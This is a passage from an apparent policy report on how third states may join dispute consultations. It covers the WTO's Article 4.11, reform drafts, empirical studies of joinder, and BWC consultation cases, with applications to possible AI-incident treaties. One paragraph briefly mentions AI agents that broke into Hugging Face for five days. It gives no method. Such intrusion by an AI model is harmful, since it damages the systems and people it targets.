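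A dispute between the EU and Russia followed the ordinary timetable. On 31 October 2014 the EU requested consultations about Russian import duties on goods including paper, palm oil and refrigerators. Ukraine asked to join on 6 November, and Japan, the United States and Indonesia asked on 14 November. Russia never notified the DSB that it had accepted these requests, and Article 4.11 did not oblige it to answer them. The EU and Russia held their consultations on 28 November, two weeks after the last requests to join and two days before the 30-day limit. The EU could have requested a panel at the end of December but waited until 26 February 2015, and the DSB set one up on 25 March.

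### Why the complainant controls access

A WTO member can request consultations under two articles of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's main agreement on goods. Article XXII covers any matter affecting the operation of the agreement. Article XXIII is for a member that believes it is losing benefits it is due under the agreement, usually because another member has broken the rules. Many complaints fit under both articles, and the complainant chooses which one to use.

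Article 4.11 applies only to consultations under Article XXII and the equivalent provisions of other WTO agreements, so third states cannot use it to join consultations under Article XXIII. Argentina's delegate said that a complainant could keep the talks bilateral by choosing Article XXIII, but could not turn away particular states if it chose Article XXII (WTO, *Minutes of Meeting*, 2005). *Who Gets to Be In the Room?* (Johns and Pelc, 2014) treats the choice between the two articles as a way for complainants to limit participation.

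Colombia asked to join the consultations on Thailand's complaint about the tariff preferences that the European Communities (EC), as the WTO then called the EU, gave to developing countries. Colombia received such preferences itself, but its request was refused. Third states were, however, admitted to the consultations on Brazil's complaint about the EC's treatment of soluble coffee. A state in Colombia's position will see little practical difference between being shut out by the complainant's choice of article and being shut out by the respondent's view of its interest. But the distinction matters to anyone drafting a similar clause, because a better test of interest would not help a third state if the complainant could still choose a closed procedure.

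Respondents can also admit some states and leave out others. In December 2019 Indonesia was in dispute with the EU over measures on palm oil and biofuels made from it. Colombia asked to join in a request dated 20 December, according to the WTO's *European Union* (2019), and Argentina, Costa Rica, Guatemala, Malaysia and Thailand also asked. The EU accepted all of them except Argentina, according to the WTO's *European Union*. When Malaysia brought a parallel complaint, Argentina, Colombia and Indonesia asked to join, and the EU accepted only Colombia and Indonesia, according to the WTO's *European Union and certain Member states*. Neither notice explains why the EU left Argentina out. The EU may have had a good reason, since Argentina is better known for soybeans than for palm oil, but the clause did not require the EU to state it.

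### Third parties before a panel

If consultations fail and the case goes to a panel, other states can take part much more easily. Under Article 10 of the DSU, any member with a "substantial interest" can participate as a "third party" by notifying the DSB. Article 10 does not specify a trade interest, and the respondent cannot refuse. *The State of Play of the DSU Review* (Holzer 2011) reports that nobody examines whether the interest is substantial. A state need only come forward at the DSB meeting that sets up the panel or within ten days of it.

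A third party receives the complainant's and respondent's submissions for the panel's first meeting. It can make a written submission and speak at a session set aside for third parties, and the panel must reflect its arguments in the report. A panel can grant further rights, such as attendance at later meetings. A third party cannot appeal, but it can be heard if one of the main parties does. A third party that thinks the measure harms its own rights can start a separate case, which goes to the same panel where possible.

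A state can become a third party without having joined the consultations, so a respondent that refuses its request to join in the first month may still face it before the panel. But a panel examines a dispute that the parties have failed to settle, so Article 10 does not let a third party influence a settlement or learn how the respondent explained its conduct in private.

The rule for joining consultations is stricter because they are meant to help two governments reach a deal, and each extra participant may make that harder. A panel's reading of a WTO agreement, by contrast, can affect every member. The same reasoning would apply to talks about a frontier AI incident if they were meant to settle a claim between two states. It would be weaker if they were meant to find out what an AI system had done and whether it might do it elsewhere, since other governments could have evidence.

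### The proposal to reverse the default

WTO members have argued about Article 4.11 for more than twenty years. The WTO's *Proposal by Costa Rica* (2003) recommends changing the limit on joining consultations, as part of a wider plan to strengthen the position of third parties. RIETI, a Japanese research institute, records that the chairman's draft of May 2003 included better conditions for states wanting to join.

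In February 2005 Argentina, Brazil, Canada, India, Mexico, New Zealand and Norway proposed a more radical "all or nothing" rule, under which a respondent could refuse one state's request only if it refused them all. WTO delegates called these seven the G-7, a different group from the G7 of rich countries. They complained that respondents could reject requests arbitrarily and treat third states unequally. They did not try to define "substantial trade interest", because earlier reformers had failed to agree on a definition. Under their rule, the EU would have had to accept Argentina's request in the Indonesian palm oil dispute or refuse the other five as well.

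Hong Kong agreed with the complaint but thought this remedy too rigid. Its delegate argued in the WTO's *Minutes of Meeting* (2006) that a respondent that doubted one request might start routinely rejecting everyone. Hong Kong proposed that every third state be presumed accepted unless the complainant or the respondent, together or separately, rejected it. This would have made acceptance the default, but it would also have given the complainant a veto that it does not have under Article 4.11.

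The version that came closest to adoption appeared in July 2008, in a consolidated draft of the whole DSU (JOB(08)/81, announced in Saborío Soto, 2008, *Special Session of the Dispute Settlement Body*). Ronald Saborío Soto, the Costa Rican ambassador who chaired the talks, issued the draft on his own responsibility and based it mainly on members' proposals. Under its Article 4.11(b), a third state would join unless, within seven days of receiving the request, the respondent notified that state and the DSB that the claim of substantial interest was not well-founded. The complainant would have no veto. Third states would still have ten days to ask to join, and a refused state could still open its own consultations.

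The draft had more than one source. The presumption of acceptance resembles Hong Kong's 2006 proposal, but a Taiwanese delegate attributed the clause to the G-7, and Switzerland complained that Hong Kong's wording had been left out. Both remarks come from 林 (2009), *出席 WTO 爭端解決機構 2009 年 7 月 14 日至 17 日特別會議*, a Taiwanese official's record of four days of negotiations in July 2009.

The change would have mattered in the EU's dispute with Russia. All four states had asked to join by 14 November 2014, so with no reply from Russia, the last of them would have been admitted about a week before the consultations. It would have helped Argentina less if the EU was determined to keep it out, because the EU could have objected in time. Japan's delegate made much the same point in 2009, supporting the text but saying that it added certainty and predictability rather than rights.

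Other delegations had more specific objections, as 林 records. Canada said the draft still did not settle how to decide whether an interest was substantial. Taiwan, often a third party, said it had experienced arbitrary decisions by respondents and that the new text would still allow them. India wanted more than seven days because developing countries needed longer. The EU thought seven days was enough and pointed out that delegations had to prepare and arrange travel.

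The United States asked what would happen in urgent cases, where a request to join might arrive after the consultations had taken place. The draft did not solve this, because a third state could use its full ten days and the respondent its full seven, for a total of 17, while urgent consultations must begin within ten days. Most of the members in the room were usually complainants or respondents, and the chairman asked whether they were looking for ways to stop third states from gaining rights.

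WTO members seemed close to agreement on third-party participation in consultations in 2015. Kanth (2015) reported in *Azevedo striving to show progress in DSU talks, conclude ITA-2* that the chairman counted it among several minor issues that were ready for a final deal. But members disagreed about whether to adopt the easy parts first, because some feared this would reduce the chance of a more ambitious package. In December, Saborío Soto (2015) reported in *Special Session of the Dispute Settlement Body* that members had not agreed on any specific outcome in time for that month's ministerial conference in Nairobi.

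By the next serious attempt at reform, the WTO had a larger problem because its Appellate Body, which hears appeals from panels, had been unable to work since December 2019. The United States had blocked the appointment of new members. South Centre's *Commentary on WTO Reform Facilitator Report* (2025) quotes ministers' 2022 promise to hold talks aimed at a fully functioning dispute system by 2024. Joinder is not among the main subjects of the February 2024 reform text listed in *The Uncertain Future of WTO Dispute Settlement* (Van den Bossche, 2024). Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of developing countries, named third-party rights as one of those countries' concerns in its criticism of the text. Members then missed the deadline, according to Agence Europe's *Reform of Dispute Settlement Body will not be completed before end of* (2024). The reversed default has never become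 law, and respondents still decide under the original wording.

Other agreements have also adopted the original test. The text of the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, a trade agreement among Asian and Pacific countries, requires a "substantial trade interest", according to the version published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. It gives a third state seven days to ask to join consultations, three fewer than the WTO does.

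### The five questions, and what depends on trade

1. Who may ask? Any WTO member may, if the complainant has used Article XXII. This works because the WTO circulates the request. Circulation does not depend on trade, and an AI agreement could copy it, perhaps with the technical details removed.

2. On what interest? The third state needs a substantial trade interest, and this is the part of the clause that depends most on trade. A palm oil exporter can point to customs figures showing how much it sells and to whom. No government collects comparable figures on what foreign AI agents do in its country.

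3. Who decides? The respondent does, although the complainant can prevent the question from arising. In a trade dispute the third state can at least support its claim with public statistics. After an AI incident, the state of origin would be judging a claim about its own company, possibly with evidence that the third state had never seen. Reversing the default would help when the state of origin was slow or indifferent, but not when it had something to hide.

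4. What does the joined state receive? It gets a place in confidential talks. Article 4.11 does not mention documents or give the joined state a veto over a settlement. Confidentiality may be enough to protect a bargaining position on tariffs, but it is a thinner safeguard for an unpatched software flaw.

5. What happens if the request fails? The refused state can start its own consultations and then ask for a panel, or wait to become a third party in the original case. The first step would be easy to copy. The rest needs legal duties that a state of origin could break and a tribunal that could say so. Even at the WTO this threat has weakened, because a losing party can now appeal to a body that has no members to hear the case.

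The timetable is also designed for trade. A tariff can stay in force for years, so waiting a month for talks does limited further damage. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were active for five days, and even under the WTO's urgent procedure, the first meeting might have taken place only after they had finished. Such a meeting could still help other states look for similar intrusions.

The ten-day deadline for joining would be harder to meet. Suppose Australia had requested consultations with the United States on 24 September 2026, the day it made the Medicare breach public, and every government had received the request that day. New Zealand would have had until 4 October to ask to join. An exporter can usually tell within ten days whether it sells the product in dispute, but Australia took 84 days to learn of the breach. An AI agreement could instead start the ten days when a third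 state learned that the incident might affect it. The consulting states would then have to accept that others might join late.

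## How often states join trade consultations, and with what results

States join trade consultations much less often than their exports would suggest, even though a third party needs only one representative in the room, who doesn't have to speak. Researchers have used WTO records from 1995 onward to study why so few states join, whether joining makes settlements harder to reach, and whose exports grow afterwards. They broadly agree about the numbers but partly contradict one another about the results.

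### How many states join, and which ones

Johns and Pelc (2013) report in *Fear of Crowds in WTO Disputes* that the average dispute has just under four third parties. Based on which countries export the disputed products to the respondent, they calculate that it should have more than 14. Their sample consists of 321 disputes about goods, up to the WTO's 423rd case. They left out about a fifth of the caseload, such as disputes over intellectual property laws, because they couldn't tell from export figures who had a stake in those. The figure of 14 is a prediction from trade data, so some of the gap may reflect governments' lack of interest in joining.

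Kucik and Pelc (2015), in *Measuring the Cost of Privacy*, report a mean of 3.2 third parties per dispute but a median of one, so at least half of their disputes had one third party or none. Only five had more than fifteen. In their main sample of 242 disputes, states joined as third parties 650 times and trading partners of the respondent stayed out 6,800 times, so about one in eleven of the states that might have joined did so. Some members join habitually. The EU had been a third party 114 times and the United States 93 times.

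Disputes filed under Article XXII of the GATT, which opens consultations to other states, average 2.5 third parties, against 0.8 for disputes under Article XXIII, where consultations are closed. These figures come from Johns and Pelc's 2014 paper on how complainants limit participation. The 0.8 presumably consists mostly of states that joined later, at the panel stage. Both averages are below the "just under four" reported in the 2013 paper, so the two papers must differ in their samples or counting methods.

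Johns and Pelc say in the 2013 paper that respondents almost never refuse requests to join, and they mention only a handful of refusals, all in the WTO's first years. They attribute this to the refused state's right to file its own complaint, which would burden the respondent far more than another delegation in the room. But the evidence they cite for this dates from 1998, and the EU later left Argentina out of both palm oil disputes. A count of refusals also leaves out respondents that didn't answer, like Russia in 2014, and states that never asked because the complainant had used Article XXIII. Even so, it would take a great many unrecorded refusals to explain a gap of ten states per dispute.

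The amount of trade at stake better explains which states join. *Participation in WTO Dispute Settlement* (Bown 2005) found that the size of a country's exports was an important influence on whether it took part in disputes from 1995 to 2000. Johns and Pelc found the same over a longer period. They also tested the theory that states stay out for fear of angering the respondent. States that received more aid from the respondent were slightly less likely to join, but the difference was not statistically significant, and dependence on the respondent's market had no effect. Richer states were, if anything, less likely to join than poorer ones. States that had been third parties before were more likely to join, while experience as a complainant made no difference.

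### Private and shared benefits

Whether joining is worthwhile depends on what a state would get without joining. Johns and Pelc distinguish private benefits, which go only to the states that take part, from public benefits, which reach every exporter of the product whether or not its government joined.

*US–Cotton*, in which Brazil challenged American subsidies to cotton farmers, has been cited as an example of a private benefit. Under a deal with Brazil, the United States kept the subsidies but paid $147.3 million a year into a new Brazilian Cotton Institute, and Brazil suspended its case. Other cotton producers still faced subsidised American competition, though some may have benefited from the deal later. In 2012 Brazil announced that money from the institute would go to developing countries, and Paraguay, a third party in the case, looked likely to be the first new recipient. Brazil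 had already funded cotton programmes in Benin and Chad, which were also third parties.

Johns and Pelc take this as a sign that joining benefits even small states. This evidence is rather weak, because Brazil chose the recipients years after the consultations and might have helped poor cotton producers anyway. The deal also came after Brazil had won its case, whereas their theory is mainly about early, private settlements.

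The United States' win in *Japan–Apples* helped every country that wanted to sell apples to Japan. In 2002 the United States challenged Japanese restrictions on imported apples, which Japan justified as protection against the fruit-tree disease fire blight. The panel and the Appellate Body found that Japan lacked sufficient scientific evidence that ripe apples could spread the disease. The chairman of New Zealand's growers' association said that they hoped to "piggy-back" on whatever the Americans negotiated. New Zealand sold Japan almost no apples in 2005. It sold 21,865 kg in 2008, more than twice that in 2010 and three times as much again in 2011.

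Johns and Pelc call this benefit huge, although 21,865 kg is roughly one shipping container. The precedent may have been worth more than the sales. Australia had kept New Zealand's apples out for 85 years, and New Zealand's trade minister said in 2005 that a case against Australia was unnecessary at that point because the WTO had already ruled on the issue. New Zealand brought a case two years later, so the earlier ruling had not been enough to open Australia's market.

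Under the WTO's most-favoured-nation principle, a concession to one member, such as a tariff cut, must apply to all. But other members can hold the consulting states to this only if they know what was agreed, and the notice that states must give of a settlement can contain very little detail. The 91 notices that Kucik and Pelc collected averaged 28 pages when the parties had settled after a ruling and nine when they had settled without one. Hungary and Croatia wrote a single sentence saying that they had found a satisfactory solution. A Japanese trade official told Kucik and Pelc that one of Japan's main reasons for joining disputes is to stop the parties from favouring each other.

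### Whether third parties make settlement harder

About 63% of disputes never reach a panel ruling. In roughly half of these, the parties announce an agreed solution, and in the rest the complainant drops the matter. *Three's a Crowd* (Busch and Reinhardt, 2006) studied disputes filed up to 2002 and found that third parties make early settlement less likely. As Kucik and Pelc summarise the argument, negotiators feel they must look tough in front of other governments, which makes them less willing to compromise. As few as five third parties seemed to make an agreed solution almost impossible.

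The size of the average effect is less clear. Busch and Reinhardt estimate that disputes without third parties are 38% more likely to settle, which could mean a relative difference or a gap of 38 percentage points. If 60% of disputes without third parties settled, the rate for disputes with third parties would be about 43% on the relative reading and 22% on the percentage-point reading.

Kucik and Pelc restate the finding as a drop of "more than half" in the odds of settlement. If "odds" means the chance of settling, this fits the percentage-point reading, in which the chance falls from 60% to 22%, but not the relative reading, in which it falls to 43%. In the strict sense, though, odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A fall from 60% to 43% cuts those odds almost exactly in half, so the relative reading is also possible. Because the size of the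 effect depends on the reading, its direction is safer to rely on.

Even the direction of third parties' effect on early settlement is open to question, because states choose which disputes to join. Johns and Pelc found that a state was 52% more likely to join when the disputed measure affected exporters in general and not just the complainant. A government may find such a measure harder to give up regardless of who joins, since any concession would benefit all those exporters. Statistical controls remove only part of this problem. Kucik and Pelc, using disputes up to 2011, also found fewer early settlements where there were more third parties, but the finding in *Three's a Crowd* is still debated. *How Do the Third Parties Contribute to WTO Dispute Resolution?* (2022), using cases from 1995 to 2012, disputes that third parties are spoilers.

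The complainant's choice of article makes the comparison harder still. In their 2014 paper, Johns and Pelc argue that third parties act as insurance for the complainant. Each brings its own arguments and interests to the panel, so a win looks less complete and a loss less damaging. This appeals to a complainant that expects to lose. The 2013 paper expresses the same idea as a formula. If the complainant's chance of winning is p, n third parties change its expected result before a panel by (1 − 2p)n. With four third parties, a complainant with a 30% chance of winning gains 1.6, and one with a 70% chance loses 1.6.

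Article XXII lets more states join consultations, but the 2014 paper argues that, for a given number of third parties, disputes filed under it should settle more often. A complainant with a weak case has the most reason to want insurance, so it files under the open article. It also has the most reason to settle, because it would probably lose before a panel. Anyone who simply compared open consultations with closed ones might wrongly conclude that openness does no harm, because the weakness of the open cases would hide the effect of the third parties.

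### The "fear of crowds" model

Johns and Pelc explain the gap between four third parties and 14 by reasoning that, if third parties make settlement less likely, a state that wants a dispute settled has a reason to stay away. The details here come from their 2013 draft. The final version, *Fear of Crowds in World Trade Organization Disputes* (2016), reaches the same conclusion.

In their model, the complainant knows how strong its case is but nobody else does. Each affected state decides whether to join. The complainant then demands a concession, and the respondent either accepts it, which settles the dispute, or refuses and leaves the decision to a panel. The complainant's demand, as a share of all the trade at stake, is

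x = p + (2(1 − p)n + k) / T

where p is its chance of winning, n is the number of third parties, k is what litigation costs each side and T is the total trade at stake. With p = 0.5, k = 1 and T = 20, the complainant demands 55% when there are no third parties and 75% when there are four.

Complainants demand more when more third parties join, because third parties make a settlement more valuable to the respondent. A state that has taken part in a settlement is less likely to bring its own complaint later. But the respondent must refuse large demands more often than small ones, or complainants with weak cases would bluff by demanding as much as those with strong cases. More third parties therefore lead to more refusals and more litigation.

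An example with invented numbers, not Johns and Pelc's, shows how this affects a state deciding whether to join. Suppose a settlement gives 10 to each state that has joined and nothing to the others. A ruling gives 4 to every affected state, being heard by the panel adds 0.5, and joining subtracts 1.

If few other states have joined and the chance of a settlement is 0.7, a state that stays out can expect 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. If it joins, the chance of a settlement falls to 0.6, and it can expect 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4.5 = 7.8. Joining therefore gains it 6.6, or 5.6 after subtracting the cost of 1. If so many states have joined that a settlement is impossible, the state gets 4 if it stays out and 4.5 if it joins, and the extra 0.5 is less than the cost of joining.

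The second case in the example depends on the cost of joining, but joining is free in Johns and Pelc's model. They assume instead that every affected state prefers a settlement to litigation, whether or not it joins. Suppose a settlement is worth 8 to states that stay out and 9 to those that join, while a ruling is worth 4 and 4.2 respectively. If joining lowers the chance of a settlement from 0.7 to 0.6, a state's expected payoff is 7.08 if it joins and 6.8 if it stays out, so it joins. If so many others have joined that the chance is already down to 0.3, and one more would lower it to 0.2, the state's expected payoff is 5.16 if it joins and 5.2 if it stays out. It therefore stays out, even though joining is free and states that join do better under either outcome.

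A state that exports a great deal of the product also gains more from taking part, so it is more willing to join when many other states do. The model therefore predicts that third parties will have larger stakes on average in disputes that have many of them, and Johns and Pelc found this pattern in the data. One might have expected the opposite, with the largest exporters joining first and smaller ones following.

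#### How Johns and Pelc tested it

States' decisions to join depend on one another, so simply comparing disputes that many states joined with disputes that few joined could not separate cause from effect. Johns and Pelc needed an instrument, which is a variable that changes how many other states join without directly affecting the state in question. They used the rest of the world's trade stake, meaning the value of the disputed products that all the other outside states exported to the respondent in the year before the dispute. To study New Zealand's decision in a dispute about apples, for example, they use the other outside states' apple exports to the respondent to predict how many of those states will join, and then test whether New Zealand is less likely to join when the predicted number is larger.

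A state is much less likely to join trade consultations when many other third parties are involved. When the number of third parties rises from the average to one standard deviation above it, a state's chance of joining falls from 18.7% to 6.8%. The result held after controlling for wealth, experience, aid and the complainant's choice of article. It also contradicts the idea that states stay out mainly because they fear the respondent, since fearful states should feel safer joining when others do.

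The main weakness is the instrument, which works only if other countries' exports influence a government solely by changing how many of those countries join. They might also influence it in other ways. If the rest of the world sells a thousand times as many apples to Japan as New Zealand does, New Zealand may expect the larger exporters to get the restrictions lifted without its help. It would then stay out because it could free-ride rather than because it feared spoiling a settlement. Johns and Pelc control for the absolute value of a state's own exports, but this does not rule out such free-riding.

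The model can also produce the opposite result. If private benefits are small and being heard matters a great deal, states join because others have joined. Johns and Pelc think this happened in 2002, when the United States raised steel tariffs and 13 governments quickly joined a dispute that nobody expected to settle. They consider such cases rare. But nobody can tell in advance which kind of dispute a case is, so the statistics support only the claim that, on average, crowds deter states from joining.

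They also tested whether states hurry to join before too many others do. The first third party joined 14 days after the dispute began, on average, and others followed less than two days apart, although the consultations lasted 146 days. This timing is weaker evidence of a rush than it seems, because every third state faces the same ten-day deadline and the dates would cluster even if no state cared what the others did.

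Johns and Pelc see the same behaviour in talks about government debt, where many creditors leave the negotiating to a small group because a failed deal would hurt them all. This reasoning applies only when the parties are negotiating a deal that could fail.

### Who gains after a dispute

Settlement terms are often secret, but customs data are public, and several researchers have used the data to see which states exported more after a dispute. Besides Kucik and Pelc, the main studies are Bechtel and Sattler (2015), *What Is Litigation in the World Trade Organization Worth?*, and Shin and Ahn (2019), *Trade Gains from Legal Rulings in the WTO Dispute Settlement System*. Bechtel and Sattler studied only panel rulings, so their results do not apply directly to settlements.

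| Study | Sample | Method | Main estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kucik and Pelc | 242 disputes about goods, 1995–2011 | Compare complainants' exports with other members' for five years, allowing for earlier trade | Complainants about 55% ahead after early settlements, but only 4% ahead after rulings |
| Bechtel and Sattler | Pairs of countries with a panel ruling, and similar pairs without one | Match the pairs and compare how their trade changes over three years | Complainants' exports in the sector up by about $7.7 billion, with no systematic advantage over third parties |
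| Shin and Ahn | 316 disputes, 1995–2010 | Compare trade before and after, using disputes that the complainant dropped as a baseline | Third parties' exports grow proportionally less than non-participants' after legal wins and agreed solutions |

Kucik and Pelc's comparison is the most relevant to joinder because it suggests that private talks favour the state that started them. They put the complainants' advantage after early settlements at 68%, but their own predicted figures, $750,000 a year in exports for complainants and $484,000 for others, give 55%. After rulings, when everyone could read the facts of the case, the advantage almost disappeared. The result held when they excluded the United States and the EU as complainants, so it does not simply reflect the power of the largest economies.

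A complainant may sue over a barrier that hurts it more than anyone else, and so gain more when the barrier is removed. Kucik and Pelc reply that this could explain their result only if such disputes settled early more often than others, and they found no sign of that. Disputes over anti-dumping duties, which usually target particular exporters, went to a ruling more often than most. This answer is good but incomplete, because the parties still chose which disputes to settle, and a complainant may settle when it has been offered an unusually good deal.

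#### Whether third parties protect those outside

Kucik and Pelc also argue that third parties help states that never joined, because the two disputing states find it harder to make a deal that favours only themselves when other governments are watching. In disputes that settled early, non-participants exported more if third parties had taken part. One third party was enough to have this effect, even without a large stake of its own.

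The size of this effect is doubtful. Kucik and Pelc write that the presence of any third party multiplies non-participants' exports by 3.43, but that figure is the coefficient in a model that measures imports in logarithms. Taken literally, it would mean an increase of about thirty-fold, which is not believable. The evidence that third parties reduce the complainant's advantage is weaker still. Kucik and Pelc say the complainant gets 1.6 times what non-participants get when there is one third party, and 1.18 times when there are ten, but the coefficient for this change is almost zero and far from statistically significant. The study gives some reason to think that observers restrain private deals, but no reliable estimate of how much.

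The paper treats the secrecy of the outcome as the main problem and does not conclude that all consultations should be open. It suggests that an overseer could examine settlements afterwards, as happens in antitrust law. This would protect outsiders without adding more governments to the talks, though it would not help a state that wanted to influence them.

#### Whether joining pays

Johns and Pelc found that after a dispute, third parties exported more to the respondent than non-participants did, and their exports grew faster, even after accounting for what each had exported before. They admit that the test is simple. It assumes that governments join at random, but a government is more likely to join if its exporters are already preparing to sell more.

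Shin and Ahn, by contrast, find that after both legal wins and agreed solutions, third parties' exports grew less than those of states that had stayed out. This is partly because they include countries that sold none of the product before the dispute and measure growth on a logarithmic scale, where a first small shipment counts as an enormous increase. In dollars, third parties did much better. After agreed solutions, the average third party's exports rose from $259 million to $395 million, and the average non-participant's from $33 million to $59 million. The largest proportional gains may therefore go to new exporters, and the largest dollar gains to established ones.

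The same paper found the opposite for disputes that the complainant formally withdrew. Third parties did better than non-participants after those disputes, but there were only 13 of them, so the evidence is weak.

Bechtel and Sattler find that complainants do no better than third parties after a ruling, which fits Kucik and Pelc's result for rulings. The finding also makes joining look like a bargain, since a third party avoids most of the legal costs. But matching accounts only for differences between countries that researchers can observe, and the dollar estimate is not very stable. An earlier version of Bechtel and Sattler's paper put the complainants' gain at $9.5 billion instead of $7.7 billion.

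Kucik and Pelc found that the average non-participant exported $1.67 million a year to the respondent after an early settlement and $2.95 million after a ruling. If outsiders do better from rulings, they have no reason to worry about spoiling a settlement. That would contradict the assumption that the fear-of-crowds model, which Pelc co-wrote, uses to explain why states stay away. However, the two figures come from different disputes, and Shin and Ahn's data show that cases that go to a ruling tend to involve more trade from the start, which could account for the whole difference.

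### Use since the Appellate Body stopped working

None of these studies covers the years since the Appellate Body stopped working in 2019. The descriptive data set in Johannesson (2018), *Settling Disputes at the WTO*, ends in 2016. The studies therefore provide no average for 2025 or 2026 to compare with the earlier ones, and they don't measure how the loss of the Appellate Body affected joinder. States have continued to ask to join consultations, as the requests in the two palm oil disputes show. But palm oil is a large trade with many exporters, so these disputes may have attracted more interest than most.

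Some members have agreed to replace the missing appeals with arbitration under the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). A draft of *Institutional innovation in response to backlash* (Pelc, 2024) reports evidence that the arrangement deters its members from restricting one another's trade, and that this effect has grown over time. A binding ruling is still a real threat in disputes between MPIA members, but in other disputes the respondent can escape one by appealing.

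The fear-of-crowds model implies that this should discourage joining, because a state that spoils a settlement now has less to fall back on. In the second set of invented numbers above, the state joined when few others had. If a ruling is worth 1 to everyone instead of 4, and 1.2 to those who joined, the same state can expect 5.88 from joining and 5.9 from staying out, so it stays out. Respondents may also offer less in a settlement when they have less to fear from a ruling, which would make joining less valuable. But a state that can no longer count on a ruling to spread the benefits has more reason to watch what the other two agree. The WTO publishes every request to join as a numbered document, so researchers could test which effect is stronger by counting the requests since 2019 and comparing disputes inside the MPIA with those outside it.

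## Consultations that any treaty party can demand in arms control

Under three arms control agreements, any party can ask another to explain itself, even if the matter has not harmed the asking state. These are the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) and the Vienna Document, a military transparency agreement among the 57 states in the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). By contrast, a state that wants to join trade consultations at the WTO must claim a trade interest. One proposed AI treaty borrows from arms control procedures of this kind.

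In all three, one state's question to another can grow into a discussion among many, though at very different speeds.

| | BWC, Article V | CWC, Article IX | Vienna Document, paragraph 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for a request | Any problem with the treaty's aims or application | Doubt about compliance, or a related matter that seems ambiguous | Unusual and militarily significant activity by forces away from their normal bases |
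| First deadline | Informal meeting within 30 days | Answer within 10 days | Answer within 48 hours |
| Next step | Formal meeting within 60 days of the request | The Executive Council asks for an answer, again within 10 days | Meeting within 48 hours of a request for one |
| Who can take part | All parties | The states concerned, then the Council, with other parties as observers | The two states and any interested states they involve, then all participants |

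### Cuba's complaint against the United States

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans the development, production and possession of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. In Article V, the parties promise "to consult one another and to cooperate in solving any problems" with the treaty. *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation* (Zanders, 2023) points out that a state can use this wording to raise a matter without accusing anyone of a breach.

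The treaty text does not mention a meeting, but the parties added one at later review conferences. The Trench's *Treaties are like roses* (2022) describes the procedure. A party sends its request to Britain, Russia or the United States, the three governments that keep the treaty's official documents. They must inform all parties at once and call the informal and formal meetings within the deadlines.

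Cuba was the first country to ask for a formal meeting. In December 1996 it found an outbreak of *Thrips palmi*, a crop-eating insect, and linked it to an American anti-drug aircraft that had crossed the island with permission on 21 October. The United States replied that the pilot had released smoke to mark the aircraft's position for a Cuban airliner flying below. Cuba rejected this, took the matter to several UN bodies, and on 30 June 1997 asked for the meeting.

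The BWC meeting opened in Geneva 56 days later. Its *Report of the Formal Consultative Meeting of States Parties* (1997) lists 81 parties and three states that had signed the treaty but not ratified it. Some governments doubted that the treaty covered insects, but they agreed to hear Cuba without settling the point. Cuba asked for a way to investigate its suspicions. The United States objected that it had already given the facts, and the meeting took no action on the request.

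Some participants thought that questions remained open, while others thought that holding the meeting had itself fulfilled the duty to consult. They agreed that any party could submit comments from its own experts, and 12 did. After the August meeting, the British chairman, Ian Soutar, said in a broadcast report kept by FAS that both the flight and the infestation were clear but that the meeting could not establish a causal link between them. In December he wrote to all parties that it had not been possible to reach a definitive conclusion, partly because the subject was technically complex and time had passed.

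The governments knew both of those facts before they met in Geneva, but they lacked evidence about where the insects had come from. As Zanders notes, the United States could have asked for an independent DNA analysis. He thinks more technical input would not have changed the result, because a formal conclusion needed the agreement of every participant, including Cuba and the United States. He is right about the formal conclusion, but a good genetic study might still have persuaded most of the other governments.

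Cuba did not take the matter further, although it could have asked the UN Secretary-General to investigate or complained to the Security Council. The Trench concludes that the meeting managed the conflict well. That may be true, but a complaint to the Security Council would have been unpromising anyway because the United States could have vetoed any action.

### Russia's complaint about laboratories in Ukraine

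Nobody used the procedure again for 25 years. After invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia alleged that American-funded laboratories there were violating the BWC, and it raised the claim at the Security Council three times by the end of May. On 13 June it sent the United States questions and asked for a reply within ten days. The United States replied on the tenth day that the attached documents were largely unreadable, and promised a response within 30 days of receiving legible copies. Russia rejected this and requested a formal meeting on 29 June. Zanders found no sign that Russia had consulted Ukraine first.

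The meeting opened on 26 August, two days before the 60-day limit expired, and most of its work took place between 5 and 9 September. According to the BWC Formal Consultative Meeting's *Final report* (2022), 89 parties took part, as did Syria, which had signed the treaty but not ratified it. The sessions were private and had no official summary, but states could publish their statements. Lentzos, in *Biological weapon allegations*, counts more than 70 published papers, far more than were made public in the Cuban case.

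Russia concentrated on four things: an American patent, the germ collections in Ukrainian laboratories, a Turkish drone that could carry spraying equipment, and the American funding. Ukraine and the United States replied over two days. Lentzos then sorts the other governments' responses, and Russia's own, into five groups:

- Russia alone alleged that the United States and Ukraine had violated the treaty.
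- Eight states, including China, Cuba and Iran, stopped short of that but supported Russia's use of the procedure and thought there were questions to answer.
- 42 states rejected the allegations, 35 of them through a joint statement by the European Union and its partners.
- Twelve took no position on the allegations but expressed support for the treaty and its consultation procedure.
- 25 attended but published no view.

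Eight states supported Russia's use of the procedure, and 42 rejected its allegations. Some of these states joined a collective statement but do not appear on the attendance list, so the numbers measure declared positions better than votes in the room. Even so, press reports of a 35–7 split made Russia look less isolated than it was, because none of its supporters had endorsed the central accusation.

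The final report nevertheless records only that the participants reached no consensus. It welcomes the efforts of Russia, Ukraine and the United States to clarify their positions, in nearly the same words that the 1997 report used for Cuba and the United States. Under the consensus rule, the accuser had as much control over the formal result as the accused. Ukraine and the United States answered the questions they received in advance, but Russia kept adding new ones and said at the end that most of its claims had gone unanswered. According to Zanders, Russian delegates were already collecting signatures on the first day of the September session for a statement deploring the outcome, before the Americans and Ukrainians had finished their replies.

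Russia then became the first state to use Article VI of the BWC, which lets a party complain to the Security Council. It proposed that the Council's 15 members form a commission of inquiry and report within about a month. On 2 November 2022 two members voted in favour, three voted against and ten abstained, so the proposal failed. Zanders thinks the earlier meeting made it harder for Russia to win the Council over. The meeting's effect is hard to separate from that of statements by UN officials, who had been telling the Council since March that they knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine. Russia later stopped the treaty's review conference from mentioning either event in its final document.

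### Questions to Russia about the poisoning of Alexei Navalny

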